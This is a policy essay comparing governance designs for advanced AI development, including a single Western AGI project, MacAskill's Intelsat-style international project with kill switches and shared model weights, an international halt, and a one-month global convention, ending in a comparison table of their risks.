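Some people want Western countries to combine their efforts in one project, which could take more care because it would have fewer rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the effects much less clear:

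- *Racing.* Western companies would stop racing each other, though regulation could also slow them down. The effect on China is uncertain. Suppose America would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42. If one big project cut the American time to 30 months, America would have a year's lead and could afford to pause. But if China responded by combining its own projects and saved six months too, the lead would be six months again.
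- *Theft.* One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.
- *Power.* Nobody outside would have comparable technology or the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less need to sell its best systems to everyone else, so the rest of the world would fall further behind.

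Forethought was very unsure, but its best guess was that a single AI project would probably be worse than several because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, but acknowledges that several projects might find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Another way to divide the work is to have one closely monitored body do the expensive initial training and let competing companies adapt and sell the result. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting people around the world invest in government-regulated AI companies, and argues that this is more practical than a government-run project if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would share the profits, but owning shares would not stop a host government from seizing the company.

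*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international halt to dangerous AI advances until development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. A halt would avoid the choice between one AI project and several, but it would give whoever enforced it a great deal of power over computing, and there would have to be a fair way to decide when to end it.

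### Locks on the project

If a central project goes ahead, its designers can make it harder for someone to use it to seize power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project have internal auditors and keep the team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage separate from the people who manage that risk. It also recommends detailed plans for emergencies, including an attempted power grab by the project's own leaders. *how to make the future better* suggests restricting AI from helping with coups and having armed forces buy their AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not spread through all their AI systems.

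Forethought's note on a single Western project adds limits on how the project could use its wealth, such as bans on political lobbying and on investing in news media. But Forethought doubts that such rules would hold. Several companies check each other by competing, but a single project would have checks only as long as the people running it kept them. This is the commitment problem again, since the project might agree to every rule while weak and ignore them all later.

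The most detailed attempt at a solution is MacAskill's, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project and ban the most advanced AI training outside it. The main locks are:

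- America would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.
- Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use a kill switch to shut the data centres down.
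- If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.
- The whole arrangement would be temporary. Members would replace it within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

If countries outside the project agreed not to train advanced AI, they would get cheap access to it, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

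MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to do so at the same time. He also thinks a lone ruler would guide the future poorly, even with good intentions. Ruthless people are more likely to gain power, and once they have it, they stop hearing from equals who disagree with them.

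The rule that six of the nine founders must agree is promising, as the table of governments suggests, but the founders would be close allies who might make the same mistake. The voting shares also have a weakness, because outside investors could buy 23% of the project and companies among them would get no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, America would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two thirds. The other founders would then have to rely entirely on the six-of-nine rule.

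The physical locks might also fail. Somebody has to unlock a model to run it, and a government with soldiers at the data centre might copy the model while it is unlocked or disable the switch. MacAskill would not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, as a founder because he hopes this would make China more willing to join.

The biggest objection is that the nine founders have only about 9% of the world's people. MacAskill admits that the membership is unjust to most of the rest, but defends it as more feasible than a global democracy, which America would probably refuse to join. *AGI and World Government* adds that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion would increase it by only one or two more. But by that measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of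 ten would be as great an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to 8 billion. The project could still be coercive control for the people left out, however democratic its members were.

The real Intelsat gives some reason for hope. It began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the American member 61% of the shares. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited each member to 40% of the votes, and the United States gave up its majority, about three years later than planned. But superintelligent AI might make a country powerful enough to ignore its partners, which satellites had not done for the United States.

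MacAskill thinks his plan is the best feasible option, though he is not confident. The plan seems to conflict with Forethought's earlier guess that centralising AI would be a mistake, but this is partly because the two compare centralisation with different alternatives. MacAskill offers the international project mainly as safer than an American one, and he still worries that well-regulated private companies might be safer than either.

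### Viatopia and a one-month convention

A temporary institution has to lead to something. Forethought's essay *Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. MacAskill doesn't want people to design a perfect society in advance. But he also thinks it isn't enough to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, because superintelligent AI could bring many huge problems at once.

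He suggests that societies instead look for *societal primary goods*, things that are useful whatever future people want. His examples include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared the task to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which settled a way of making decisions and left most of them to later generations.

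Agreeing on the next stage is sensible when people can't agree on the destination, but the list is not as neutral as it looks. A community that values a simple life may not want more technology. The items can also conflict, since MacAskill wants both to keep many futures possible and to have institutions that nobody can easily overturn. The American founders faced the same problem, and they entrenched an injustice when they protected the import of slaves from any constitutional change before 1808. The list also includes a very low risk of catastrophe, but much of the disagreement is about how to achieve that, so including it doesn't settle how much power to give anyone.

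MacAskill's proposed global convention is more concrete. It appeared on 26 January 2026, the same day as his plan for the international project, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page. It would work like this:

1. Experts agree in advance on signs that AI is about to start improving extremely fast, such as test results and levels of investment. A panel decides when it has happened.
2. The United States promises beforehand to pause its most advanced AI development for one month at that point.
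3. It holds a convention during the month. Other countries can send delegates if they also pause and let others check that they have.
4. The delegates draft treaties on whatever the new technology will make urgent, including new weapons, the resources of space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

The plan turns a gradual change into a clear deadline, which might help politicians act. It also schedules the pause for a time when AI advisers would be more useful than they are now. If America were more than a month ahead, it could pause without losing its lead.

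A month is very short, though. MacAskill lists ten possible subjects, which would leave about three days for each. The American convention took nearly four months to write one constitution for a handful of states, and the conference that finished the United Nations Charter took two months, even though the great powers had prepared a draft. Negotiators spent nine years on the Law of the Sea. MacAskill replies that delegates could do most of the drafting beforehand and extend the pause if they needed to, but a longer pause would require the leading country to give up more.

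The panel could also sound the alarm too early, or wait for a sudden acceleration that never came while slower dangers built up. MacAskill concedes that the treaties might not bind the US if it soon became powerful enough to ignore them. He suggests that the US might keep its promises anyway, or that the delegates could require all further development to take place in an international project, which would help only if the project's own safeguards worked.

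### The designs compared

People could combine several of these designs, for example by having a limited agency for pathogens in a world of separate democracies.

| Design | War between states | A lone plotter | Tyranny | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state | Prevents it while the state holds together | Can police every country | Makes a permanent one possible | A faction captures it, and no other country can help |
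| Deudney's mutual restraint | Main purpose | Leaves this to each member | Guards against it | Vetoes cause deadlock, or a member breaks away |
| The narrow corridor | Little direct effect | Allows capable police | Guards against it within a country | The state gains power faster than the public |
| Rawls's consensus | Prevents it among those who share the consensus | Little direct effect | Guards against it | It turns out to have been only a truce |
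| Nozick's communities | The central authority has to stop attacks | Needs one ban for everybody | People can leave a local one | A community allows the weapon, or the centre takes over |
| Agency with one job | Covers only its own technology | Covers only its own technology | Adds a small risk | Governments keep it too weak, or its powers spread |
| Several regulated AI projects | Leaves some racing | More systems for thieves to attack | Rivals can expose each other | Companies neglect safety to stay ahead |
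| One national AI project | May speed up a race with other countries | Fewer systems to attack, but a bigger prize | Makes a coup easier | Its leaders ignore the checks |
| International AI project | Reduces racing among members | Fewer systems to attack, but a bigger prize | Members can block each other | The strongest member seizes the computers |
| International halt to dangerous AI | Reduces racing if the main powers join | Delays new AI tools for attackers | Delays AI-enabled tyranny | Someone cheats, or the enforcer abuses its power |
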